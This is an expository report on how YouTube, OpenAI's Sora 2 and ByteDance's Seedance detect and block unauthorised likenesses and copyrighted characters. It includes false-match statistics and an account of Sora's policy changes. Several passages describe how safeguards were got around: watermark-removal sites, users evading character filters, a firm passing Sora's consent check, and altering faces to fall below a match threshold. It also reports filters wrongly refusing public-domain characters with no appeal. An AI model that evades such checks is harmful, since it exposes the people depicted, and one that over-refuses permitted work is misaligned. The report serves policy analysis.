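A wrong match in Content ID also usually does less harm. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, rights holders chose to take a share of the advertising revenue in over 90 per cent of claims, so the video stayed online. People who make likeness claims don't yet have this option. Flynn's *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (2026) reports that artists can't earn money from matches to their singing voices either, although YouTube hints that this may change.

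Uploaders disputed 0.54 per cent of Content ID's automated claims in 2024, but they won over 65 per cent of Content ID disputes, usually because the claimant withdrew or didn't reply in time. If nearly all 2.2 billion claims were automated, uploaders disputed about 12 million and won nearly 8 million. The dispute rate doesn't measure how often claims are wrong, because many people may accept a wrong claim if they don't care about the revenue or don't know how to object.

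### How a face becomes a match

A face matcher finds the face in a picture, aligns it and passes it to a neural network, which turns it into an embedding. Developers train the network so that two photographs of one person get similar embeddings and photographs of different people get dissimilar ones. A common measure of the similarity between embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

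$$s = \frac{\langle a, b\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The system reports a match if the similarity $s$ reaches a threshold $T$. If both embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between them is $2 - 2s$, so a higher similarity means a shorter distance.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and Hanks's template was (0.6, 0.8). A badly lit clip of Hanks gives (0.8, 0.6), which has a similarity of 0.96 to the template. A stranger at (1, 0) scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.9 accepts the clip and rejects the stranger. But a lookalike at (0.7, 0.71) scores 0.99, which is higher than the clip's score, so no threshold can accept the clip and reject the lookalike.

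The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. The miss rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the miss rate. Biometric Update reports that in tests by NIST, the American standards institute, a mid-ranked algorithm missed 1.08 per cent of same-person pairs of border photographs at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million.

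Face-matching algorithms have improved greatly. In *Face Recognition* (2026), NIST's Patrick Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. Grother also added his own 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people. Recent algorithms ranked it first when he searched with pictures of himself that were much harder to match, including one in profile.

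These searches had a correct match because Grother was in the database. Most faces on YouTube belong to people who never enrolled, so the system should return no match for them. A system can be excellent at finding enrolled people and still wrongly match many others, because it compares every face with so many templates.

### Ten thousand templates, or a million

Let $q$ be the false match rate for one comparison and $n$ the number of enrolled people. If all comparisons are independent and equally likely to go wrong, an innocent face matches at least one enrolled person with probability

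$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

YouTube hasn't disclosed its threshold, so the table assumes a false match rate of one in a million, NIST's default for some of its tests. It also assumes 10 million videos, each showing one person who isn't enrolled.

| People enrolled | Share of innocent faces that match someone | Videos wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 950,000 |
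| 1 million | 63% | 6.3 million |
| 4 million | 98% | 9.8 million |

Suppose 10,000 people were enrolled and 10,000 deepfakes of them were added to the 10 million videos. Even if the system caught every deepfake, about ten out of every eleven matches would be wrong.

At these rates, though, each enrolled person gets an average of only ten wrong matches from 10 million videos, whether the register has ten thousand members or a million. This may be why YouTube can open the system to all adults without giving anyone too many matches to review. But with a million people enrolled, there are 10 million wrong matches in total, and someone has to review them.

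With a million people enrolled, the false match rate would have to fall to one in 100 million to bring the share of innocent faces wrongly flagged back to 1 per cent. A stricter matching threshold would bring the rate closer to that level but miss more fakes.

The table counts only face matches, but YouTube also checks for signs of AI. If that check wrongly flagged a hypothetical 5 per cent of genuine footage as synthetic, the 100,000 wrong matches in the first row would fall to 5,000. This helps lookalikes a lot if they post ordinary footage, but less if they use AI to dub their videos, change the background or smooth their skin, because the system may then correctly detect the alteration and misidentify only the face.

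### Why errors cluster

False matches are neither independent nor equally likely. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* states that they occur mainly because two faces are anatomically similar, even in excellent photographs. A person who resembles an enrolled creator will therefore match that creator repeatedly. The 100,000 wrong matches in the table might come from 1,000 people who each posted 100 videos. Errors would then affect fewer people than the formula suggests, but those people might have trouble with nearly everything they upload.

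NIST adds that the formula doesn't fit every search system, because some don't simply compare a face with each template in turn. Such systems need their own tests.

Errors also cluster by origin, age and sex. Grother shows results for one algorithm, with a threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate for two men born in the same country was:

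| Country of birth | False matches between two men from that country |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

Comparing a man from Poland with one from Ghana produced a false match at most about once in a million times. So the composition of the register matters as much as its size. If it contained 1,000 young men born in Ghana, another young man born there would have about a 48 per cent chance of falsely matching at least one of them, by the same formula. For a young man from Poland and 1,000 enrolled Poles, the chance would be 4 per cent. This algorithm's threshold is much looser than one in a million, so the absolute probabilities would be lower with a stricter one. NIST says one possible cause of such differences is that the developers' training pictures include too few people from some groups.

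Poor images cause errors too. Grother warns against using matchers outside their "capture envelope", the range of pose, lighting, sharpness and resolution in which they work reliably. In one of his examples, a face of only 32 by 24 pixels gets a high similarity score with a different person. Turning the head also raises both error rates. Videos contain many turned heads and tiny background faces, although a sensible system would skip the worst ones.

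### Twins and unrelated doubles

Identical twins are the clearest case where a better algorithm may not help. Grother names twins and siblings as causes of unusually high scores between different people, and quotes a similar warning from Apple about its face unlocking system. He says 0.7 per cent of Americans have an identical twin. If the same share applied to the 4 million creators in the Partner Program, about 28,000 of them would have one.

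Unrelated people can look very similar. *Look-Alike Humans Identified by Facial Recognition Algorithms Show Genetic Similarities* (Joshi, Rigau and colleagues, *Cell Reports*, 2022) studied 32 pairs of unrelated doubles whom the Canadian artist François Brunelle had found for a photography project. In 16 of the pairs, three face recognition programs all grouped the two people together.

This doesn't mean that half of all lookalikes would match on YouTube, because Brunelle had spent years looking for doubles, and the programs were older than today's and didn't have to meet a false match rate of one in a million. A modern system with a strict threshold would probably separate some of the 16 pairs. Still, the study shows that several independently developed programs can wrongly match the same two strangers, so adding a second matcher would not remove all the errors of the first.

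A celebrity's resemblance to a stranger is also more likely to be noticed than a private person's, because so many people know the celebrity's face. Professional impersonators cultivate such a resemblance, and whether they may use it in advertising depends on local law. The same problem arises for the singing tool when people naturally sound like a star. The tool looks for AI-generated imitations, so a tribute singer's own recording shouldn't count as one, provided the system can tell the difference.

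### Generated and stylised faces

Tests of face matchers mostly use photographs, and NIST's demographic figures come from high-quality frontal portraits. Some evidence suggests that matchers also work on realistic generated faces. In the erasure experiments by Farashah and colleagues, a celebrity recogniser identified about nine in ten pictures from the unedited model, and it may have missed some of the others only because the model drew the person badly. Arc2Face's pictures also matched the real people well, but Arc2Face generates faces from the numbers a face recogniser produces, which makes its pictures unusually easy for such programs to match.

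A realistic deepfake is probably among the easier things to match, because its maker wants it to look like the person. People can also recognise Hanks in a cartoon from his hairline, his expression and a box of chocolates on his lap, but a matcher that has learned the proportions and texture of photographed faces may miss him. Drawings are well outside the range of images it was designed for, and neither NIST's portrait results nor YouTube's published material gives an error rate for them. Detectors for fictional characters, by contrast, often mistake a similar costume for the character.

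Generators can also produce faces that don't clearly belong to any one person. Grother describes morphs, pictures that blend two people's faces to resemble both, which criminals use to let two people share a passport. A generated face could likewise match two enrolled people without being a good portrait of either. Someone who wants to avoid detection can alter a face until its score falls below the threshold, while viewers still recognise the person from the voice and the caption.

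### Human review and appeals

In YouTube's system, the enrolled person is the first human to review a match and can easily reject obvious mistakes. If the system matches a blurred face in a crowd to Hanks, he or his agent can see at once that it isn't him.

Genuine lookalikes are harder to handle. To the enrolled person, a lookalike's video appears to show their face in a scene they never filmed, as a deepfake would. YouTube's reviewers then compare the video with a still from the selfie video and see the same resemblance. They might do better with other evidence, such as years of earlier videos on the lookalike's channel.

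Police use of face recognition shows that people often fail to correct a false match even when they have such evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. Porcha Woodruff, one of those arrested, spent 11 hours in detention for a carjacking while eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was visibly not pregnant. Blocking a video is far less serious than arresting someone, but it will happen much more often, and reviewers will have much less time for each case.

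Appeals can correct errors that the reviewers miss. A lookalike can object that the video is real or that the claimant doesn't appear in it, and a claim doesn't put a strike on their channel. But Rijo notes that YouTube hasn't said how long reviews take, whether a person always carries them out or how many disputes succeed. In November 2025, some creators reported that YouTube had rejected other kinds of appeal within minutes. The appeal also comes after the block, so someone who posts about current events may win only after viewers have lost interest in the video.

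### Fewer comparisons

Unlike YouTube, a generator has the user's prompt, so it could check a finished picture against Hanks's template only when the prompt named or described him. At a false match rate of one in a million, comparing an innocent face with one template instead of a million reduces the chance of a false match from 63 per cent to one in a million. The check would not run if a user asked for "a man waiting for a bus" and the picture happened to look like Hanks.

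However, the check would miss every request that avoids the connection, such as one that supplies his photograph without his name. YouTube could similarly give more weight to a match if the video's title or description mentions the enrolled person. That would help detect fake endorsements, which only work if viewers know who is speaking, but a deepfake meant to humiliate a classmate may not name anyone.

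Another way to reduce comparisons is to enrol fewer people. CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) describes a tool for politicians and accounts with many followers. If that meant 10,000 people instead of a million, the formula would again give about 1 per cent of innocent faces matching someone. Limiting the register to public figures also makes some sense because strangers are more likely to make fakes of them, but it leaves everyone else without an automatic search. YouTube also started with a small register and has since expanded it.

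### The face register

A large register also creates a privacy problem. YouTube keeps a person's face video, full legal name and template for up to three years after they last signed in, but deletes all three if they turn the feature off. Information from the ID stays in the person's payments profile until they delete it. YouTube says it doesn't use the data to train Google's generative models without consent. A separate, optional setting lets it use face and voice templates to improve likeness detection.

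Without the ID check, anyone could enrol with a few photographs of Hanks and try to remove his real videos. But the check requires people who fear misuse of their face to give a large company a better record of it, together with their legal name. If someone stole those records, the people in them couldn't change their faces as they would a stolen password. TechRadar reported that the ID requirement was unpopular with creators.

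YouTube also has to scan the faces of people who never enrolled, including children, to check whether they match an enrolled creator. It relies on consent to process enrolled people's data and on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent, to process everyone else's. YouTube says that it discards the data of people who haven't enrolled immediately and that the system can't identify them. This assurance holds for faces without a match, but if the system mistakes a bystander for an enrolled creator, it puts the bystander's video on that creator's list, under the wrong name.

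The scan also doesn't protect people who never enrol. Some don't want to hand over biometric data, some live in countries where the feature isn't available, and many don't have a YouTube channel. Nobody under 18 can enrol, though a fake can harm a child as much as it can harm a celebrity. People who aren't enrolled can still file a privacy complaint, and a parent can file one for a child, but someone has to find the video first.

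## Sora 2: consent for faces, opt-out and then opt-in for characters

A company that runs its own generator can require permission before it makes a video, instead of searching finished videos for faces as YouTube does. OpenAI tried this with Sora 2, a model that turns text into short videos with sound. It released the model on 30 September 2025 with an invitation-only iPhone app for sharing clips. The app passed a million downloads in under five days. Less than six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

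### Opposite defaults for faces and characters

Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded a "cameo". According to 404 Media, they said three numbers and filmed themselves looking at the camera, left, right, up and down. *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that the app used this recording both to generate the person's likeness and to check that a live person was agreeing to it.

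Users then decided who else could use their cameo. OpenAI promised in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that they could withdraw permission at any time, and see and delete every video showing them, including other users' drafts. They could also add written conditions, such as "don’t put me in videos that involve political commentary", an example Creative Bloq quotes from Bill Peebles, the head of Sora. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul let the public use his cameo, which drew over a billion views in six days, according to Rosenberg's *Forgiveness Before Permission*.

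At launch, Sora 2 protected public figures by default, at least in principle, but not copyrighted characters. The day before, Reuters' Juby Babu relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Sora would draw copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out, but would not draw recognisable public figures without their permission. OpenAI had begun to inform studios and talent agencies only in the preceding week. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI* points out that they couldn't ask for a blanket removal of everything they owned.

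### What OpenAI checked and measured

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks at two stages. Before generation, classifiers examine the prompt and any uploaded picture and block requests that seem to break the rules. After generation, other models examine frames of the video, a description of the scene and a transcript of the sound. OpenAI trained one of these models, a reasoning model, specifically to apply its content policies.

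A transcript doesn't record what a voice sounds like, so checking transcripts alone can't catch an imitation of an actor's voice saying something innocuous. OpenAI also said it blocked attempts to generate music imitating living artists, but it gave no details of any check on speaking voices.

At launch, users couldn't upload videos, and OpenAI restricted uploads of photographs that showed realistic people. It also blocked requests for public figures and any video of a real person who hadn't agreed through a cameo.

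Finally, OpenAI added a visible watermark to each video, along with C2PA metadata, a signed record of the file's origin in an industry-standard format. It also kept internal search tools for tracing videos back to Sora. But websites soon offered to remove the visible watermark, and the three that 404 Media tried all did so within seconds. Even an intact watermark only shows viewers that a video is synthetic, and doesn't prevent someone from using a person's likeness or a protected character without permission.

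To test the output checks, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts designed to produce forbidden content. It ran them through a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, then measured how many unsafe videos the checks blocked and how many harmless ones they let through. The table shows the two kinds of error.

| Category | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
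| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

At a million harmless videos a day, a filter with error rates like those in the last column would wrongly block roughly 9,000 to 54,000. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the harmless test cases. If they were borderline, ordinary users would have seen fewer errors.

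The table has no rows for unauthorised likenesses or protected characters. The second row comes closest, but a classifier can do well on it by recognising nudity, without identifying the person. External testers tried to misuse people's likenesses before the launch, and OpenAI used their findings to adjust its prompt filters, blocklists and thresholds. It published no figures from those tests, so nobody outside the company could know how often Sora would generate an actor who hadn't agreed, or compare that rate with those of the fourteen image models in the Sony benchmark.

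### The first week

Users quickly filled the app with other people's characters. Their videos showed SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, putting Pikachus on a grill. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (Barkin, 2025) mentions one that put Ronald McDonald into an episode of the dating show *Love Is Blind*.

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the large Hollywood studios, objected to the opt-out itself. Its head, Charles Rivkin, said that preventing infringement on Sora was OpenAI's responsibility, not the rights holders'. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told NPR (2025) that rights holders can't feasibly find every use of their material. Even if OpenAI honoured every opt-out request, somebody at the studio would still have to think of every character to list.

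OpenAI gave way almost at once. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised rights holders more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". They would be able to specify how people could use a character or forbid its use altogether, and those who took part would get a share of the revenue. Complaints that rights holders had made directly to OpenAI probably mattered more than the Motion Picture Association's statement of Monday 6 October. Gizmodo's *You Can’t Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI’s Sora Anymore* presents the change as a response to that statement, but Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app* (2025) dates Altman's post to the Friday before.

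Changing the default also made the filter's task much harder. It now has to recognise every protected character, including those of a small comics publisher that has never contacted OpenAI, rather than only the characters whose owners have objected. No complete list of protected characters exists, since copyright doesn't depend on registration. The filter therefore has to detect whether a video looks like it shows somebody's character, even one that isn't on any list, and a cautious company will set it to refuse in doubtful cases. Altman warned that some videos would get through that shouldn't, but he didn't mention that the filter might also block legitimate ones.

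### Steamboat Willie, Winnie the Pooh and Dracula

Eight days after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that Sora was refusing requests for Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh. When the reporter asked for Dracula hanging out in Paris, the app displayed a message that the content might violate its guardrails on "similarity to third-party content". The versions of these characters in Bram Stoker's *Dracula* (1897), A. A. Milne's first book of Pooh stories (1926) and the Mickey Mouse cartoon *Steamboat Willie* (1928) are in the public domain in the United States.

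OpenAI hasn't published its definition of a similar character, but *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, gives a typical one. It counts a picture as showing a protected character if the character is recognisable, including in fan art that keeps the iconic outfit, colours and silhouette. Like the detector in the Sony benchmark, it doesn't distinguish the 1928 Mickey Mouse from later versions.

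A filter that works this way can't easily separate the two versions, because two pictures of the protected version may differ more from each other than the two versions do. Suppose a picture's embedding has only three numbers, which represent Mickey's basic shape, the features Disney added later, and his costume. The reference picture of the modern Mickey is at (1, 0.3, 0). The 1928 Mickey lacks the later features and is at (1, 0, 0), so its cosine similarity to the reference is 0.96. The modern Mickey in a spacesuit might be at (1, 0.3, 0.5), with a similarity of only 0.90. Any threshold low enough to catch the protected Mickey in the spacesuit also blocks the unprotected 1928 version.

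A developer could train a second classifier to look only for the later features, such as Mickey's white gloves. This might work for a few famous characters, but someone would have to work out which features are still protected, which the image alone doesn't show. The answer changes every January as more works come out of copyright, and it also depends on the country. In Britain, Milne's stories are protected until the end of 2026, because copyright there lasts for 70 years after the author's death and he died in 1956.

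The problem with Dracula may instead be the name, as with Sherlock Holmes, because Stoker's novel has no official picture to compare a video with. 404 Media's example doesn't show whether the prompt filter or the output classifier caused the refusal. Either way, the remedy would be a list of exceptions for public-domain characters, which would also let through some protected versions of them.

*PolicyShiftGuard* separates what a picture shows from what a service decides to do about it, so a platform for cosplayers could allow fan art that a stock photograph site would block. With this design, OpenAI could at least have changed its rules for Pooh without retraining the detector.

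Users were annoyed about losing characters such as SpongeBob, but they had other complaints too. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), a study of comments by Sora users, quotes people who said that Sora had blocked innocent videos, that it refused requests it had accepted the day before, and that they couldn't appeal. OpenAI had said in its system card that it would notify users of enforcement and give them a chance to respond, so either these users didn't know how to appeal, or a refusal to generate a video didn't count as enforcement. The comments can't show how common wrongful refusals were, since people rarely post to say that a video came out fine.

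The same study found that many users treated the filters as puzzles. In tests after the policy change, 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* found that users could still get around the filters and produce well-known characters. It argues that OpenAI could stop this only by removing the copyrighted material from the training data and retraining the model. Even that might not have been enough, since CommonCanvas learned to draw SpongeBob from openly licensed photographs.

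### People who cannot record a cameo

*Dream machine* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's block on public figures didn't cover dead celebrities or "historical figures", an exception that the system card doesn't mention. According to the paper, users treated this exception as a feature in the app's first days and made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X, among many others.

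The videos of Martin Luther King Jr. caused the most trouble. Some showed him stealing from a grocery store or fleeing the police, and Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* mentions one of him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop, as did Zelda Williams, who kept receiving AI videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams.

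On 16 October, OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate announced that Sora would no longer generate his likeness. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) reports OpenAI's view that there are strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that estates should ultimately control the use of those figures' likenesses. Other estates could now ask for the same treatment.

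OpenAI thus adopted an opt-out for dead people less than two weeks after Altman had promised to drop that approach for characters. The case for an opt-out is stronger here, because a dead person can't record a cameo and many historical figures have no estate that could agree on their behalf. Under a strict opt-in, nobody could make a video of Julius Caesar. A history teacher may also have good reasons to show King giving a speech, and a family's veto can block criticism as well as insults.

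But Rosenberg objects that the opt-out makes heirs search the internet for misuse and then ask for its removal, although OpenAI could have prevented it. The rule also best protected people with well-organised estates. Some weeks later, 404 Media still saw many videos of the dead rappers Tupac Shakur and DMX in Sora's feed and thought that the filters should probably have caught them. OpenAI's rules may have allowed these videos if no estate had objected.

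As a compromise, OpenAI could have allowed depictions of dead people by default but blocked degrading scenes. That would have required a classifier to distinguish documentary scenes from insulting ones. OpenAI's written description of each scene might have helped with crude cases such as the monkey noises. OpenAI's published figures don't cover this kind of judgement either.

### Bryan Cranston and the limits of consent

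The rule for living actors was strict from the start, but the filters didn't always enforce it. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, told SAG-AFTRA that users had generated his face and voice without his permission. On 20 October he, the union, OpenAI, the talent agencies CAA and UTA and an association of agents published a joint statement. According to SAG-AFTRA (2025), OpenAI expressed regret for these "unintentional generations". OpenAI had strengthened its guardrails and, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns*, promised to deal with complaints quickly.

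OpenAI could stop the King videos by changing the rules that had allowed them, but the Cranston videos already broke its rules, so it had to find out why its filters had missed them. The parties didn't explain what had gone wrong or publish any measurements of how well the repair worked. In TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*, the union's president, Sean Astin, says the case had a positive resolution. Cranston has a union and agents who can get OpenAI's attention, while an unknown person would have had to use the app's reporting button.

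Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, told Ostrovsky that it had got past Sora's consent check within 24 hours, and had done so for every public figure it tried to impersonate. Its chief executive thought any clever teenager could do the same. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated system to do this, and said it was continually strengthening Sora. Reality Defender has an interest in making deepfakes look hard to stop, but OpenAI didn't dispute the result.

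An impostor who passes such a check does more harm than one who gets past a prompt filter, because the service then has a record of consent and no longer applies its block on public figures. The impostor's account, rather than the person in the videos, presumably also gets control over drafts and deletions. Asking for official identification, as YouTube does, would make impersonation harder. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher whom Ostrovsky interviewed, recommends ID checks for platforms like Sora, but acknowledges that users lose their anonymity.

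### A licence for 200 characters

In December 2025, Disney announced that it would license more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars* to OpenAI for three years, for use in Sora and ChatGPT's image generator. It also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. From early 2026, users would have been able to make short videos with Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader or characters from *Frozen*, and Disney+ would have shown a selection of them.

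The licence covered only animated, masked and creature characters, and no actor's face or voice. It included Han Solo, but only in animated or illustrated form. This restriction avoided the problem of the *Cheers* robots, because a realistic Han Solo would have had to look like the actor Harrison Ford, whose likeness Disney wasn't licensing.

With a blocklist, a filter needs to answer only one question, whether the video shows a protected character. If it does, the service refuses. A licence turns this into a system of permissions, in which recognising the character is just the beginning. The service then has to find out

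1. which character it is and who owns it,
2. whether the video shows a version that the licence covers,
3. whether it also has permission for everyone else in the video,
4. whether the scene meets the owner's conditions.

The filter would allow a video of Elsa on a bicycle but block one of Elsa next to Mario, unless Nintendo had also agreed. A video of Elsa next to a user's friend would need the friend's cameo. The filter would also have to allow a drawn Han Solo and block a photorealistic one, so it would have to distinguish two versions of the same character, which it apparently couldn't do for Mickey Mouse.

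A blocklist filter that confuses one protected character with another still refuses the request, but a permission system that mistakes an unlicensed character for a licensed one would release a video it should have blocked. Public-domain characters would also remain difficult. The licence included Cinderella, who is much older than Disney's film, and a user who wanted the fairy-tale heroine might have got Disney's version, or a refusal because the scene broke Disney's conditions.

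The deal never closed, so it is unknown how well OpenAI would have handled any of this. Disney had announced that the deal was subject to final contracts and approval by both companies. When it collapsed, 404 Media noted that users had never been able to make anything with the characters.

### The closure

On 23 March 2026, OpenAI published an updated description of its safeguards, *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI now let users make videos from photographs of family and friends if they declared that the people shown had agreed, without requiring recorded consent from those people. OpenAI said it applied stricter content rules to these videos. Visible watermarks now appeared on "many" videos, whereas OpenAI had promised them on all videos in its launch post.

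The next day OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. Disney's investment was also cancelled, and a source cited in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* said that no money had changed hands. According to Disney Tourist Blog, Reuters reported that Disney's team learned of the decision 30 minutes after a meeting with OpenAI.

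OpenAI gave computing power and a narrower focus as its reasons. The outside reporting largely agrees:

- Axios reported that Sora used a lot of computing power at a time of shortage, and that downloads had fallen by 45 per cent by January.
- ARY News' *OpenAI Sora shutdown driven by massive costs and declining usage* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, according to which the number of users peaked at about a million and then fell below 500,000, while Sora cost roughly $1 million a day.
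- Victor Tangermann, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, summarises the same investigation and stresses that neither the bills nor the copyright risk was decisive. OpenAI wanted the computing power for its coding and business products.

Stricter filters may have driven some users away. Gizmodo quotes a user who called copyrighted material "the only reason this app was so fun". But new apps also lose users as the novelty wears off, and none of these reports contains evidence that the safeguards, or their failures, led to the closure.

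Sora may return. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on talks about its future. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary, says a start-up founded by Peebles, Jeffrey Katzenberg (a former Disney executive) and a third partner would adapt the model for film-makers. The parties hadn't settled whether the start-up would get the weights. Most of the safeguards OpenAI described for Sora were checks around the model, so a company that received only the weights would get a model that can generate SpongeBob and would have to build its own filters.

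## Seedance 2.0 and Grok: likenesses taken from uploaded photographs

Shortly before it closed, Sora started letting users animate photographs of family and friends if they declared that those people had agreed. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, two other services let users upload photographs of real people, and both had to restrict this within two weeks. They were Seedance 2.0, a video model from ByteDance (the Chinese company behind TikTok), and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

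### Where the face comes from

A generator that accepts photographs takes the upload as a second input alongside the prompt. If $c$ is the embedding of the prompt and $r$ is the uploaded photograph, the network's noise estimate becomes $\epsilon(z, c, r)$. Developers can train such a network by giving it one picture of a person as $r$ and having it denoise another picture of the same person. The network denoises most accurately when it carries over the features that identify the person, so it learns to do this and can then do it with faces that were not in its training data.

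Editing a photograph can take even less. In one common method, the program marks the area to change and generates new content only there:

$$x_{\text{new}} = m\,x_{\text{gen}} + (1 - m)\,x_{\text{photo}}.$$

The mask $m$ is 1 inside the marked area and 0 elsewhere. If the face lies outside the marked area, the program copies it from the photograph instead of having the model draw it.

Filtering the training data or erasing a name doesn't help against either technique, and erasing a face requires photographs of each person to be protected. To protect everyone, a service has to examine the upload, the requested change or the result.

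Seedance 2.0 accepts up to nine uploaded pictures, three videos and three audio clips per request, according to *Seedance 2.0 Real Human*, ComfyUI's guide for users of its video-making program. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* says the model can also replace the subject of an existing video with one from a picture.

### A voice from a photograph

ByteDance opened Seedance 2.0 for testing in its Chinese app Jimeng on 7 February 2026. Two days later Pan Tianhong, a popular Chinese video maker, demonstrated the model with a single photograph of himself. It recreated his voice and his office and generated a view of him from behind, according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reports that he had supplied no recording of his voice.

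A photograph of someone's face gives a model little information about their voice and none about their office. ByteDance had probably trained the model on Pan's videos, so that his photograph, like a name, prompted it to reproduce what it had already learned about him, though neither report establishes this. If so, leaving his videos out of the training data would have protected his voice but not his face. The model could only have guessed at the voice of someone who had never appeared in a public video.

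The same day, Jimeng's operators stopped accepting photographs and videos of realistic people as references. Jimeng and Doubao, another ByteDance app, began requiring users to record their own face and voice before making an avatar, much as Sora had done with its cameos.

### Cruise, Pitt and the studios' letters

On 11 February the Irish director Ruairí Robinson posted a clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. He said he made it with a two-line prompt (TechSpot, 2026). If he used only that prompt, ByteDance's new restriction didn't apply, because he uploaded nothing and the actors' faces came from the model's weights. Other clips showed Tom Hanks, Anne Hathaway, Spider-Man and Bryan Cranston as Walter White (Information Age, 2026).

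Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of offering "a pirated library" of Disney's characters. Paramount sent one a day later, and Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony Pictures soon followed. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association sent its own, which Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* calls its first to a major AI company. ByteDance had already promised stronger safeguards, but the association wanted a written list of specific steps within a week.

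The studios wrote mainly about characters, while the actors' union SAG-AFTRA complained about the use of its members' voices and faces. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she worried more about personal and emotional harm to identifiable people, including private individuals, than about Disney's commercial losses.

In mid-March ByteDance paused the model's worldwide release, as sources close to the company confirmed to Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026). The pause was short. By 25 March ByteDance was extending the model to more countries through its video editor CapCut, and on 7 April it reached the United States. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) lists the safeguards that came with this release:

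- users could not make videos from pictures or videos that contained real faces,
- filters blocked protected characters,
- an invisible watermark let ByteDance recognise a video after someone had altered it or shared it elsewhere.

An outside company had tried to break these safeguards before the release, but ByteDance published no error rates. OpenAI gave partial error rates for Sora.

On 17 August ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association signed an agreement on safeguards for Seedance and for ByteDance's image model, Seedream. TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* notes that the two sides didn't readily share specifics. Their statements, reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), concern copyright and intellectual property and contain no commitments to actors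 or to private people whose photographs someone uploads.

By then a successor was available. CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026) announced a model that takes up to 50 references for one clip. ByteDance planned to release it from August to subscribers over 16 in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America, a list that leaves out the United States. The announcement forbids unauthorised use of a likeness but doesn't mention the block on real faces. APIYI, which resells access to both models, says the two models have the same rules for faces.

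### How a real person can appear

What users can do with a photograph of a real person depends on where they use Seedance. According to Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026), Firefly rejects any reference image or video that contains a real human face, although users can still describe a face in the prompt or switch to another model.

ComfyUI does let people use their own faces, after a check by ByteDance:

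1. The user uploads a portrait and gets a link.
2. The person opens the link on a phone or computer and completes a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. It takes less than a minute.
3. ByteDance issues one identifier for the person and another for the picture, which the user can now turn into a video.
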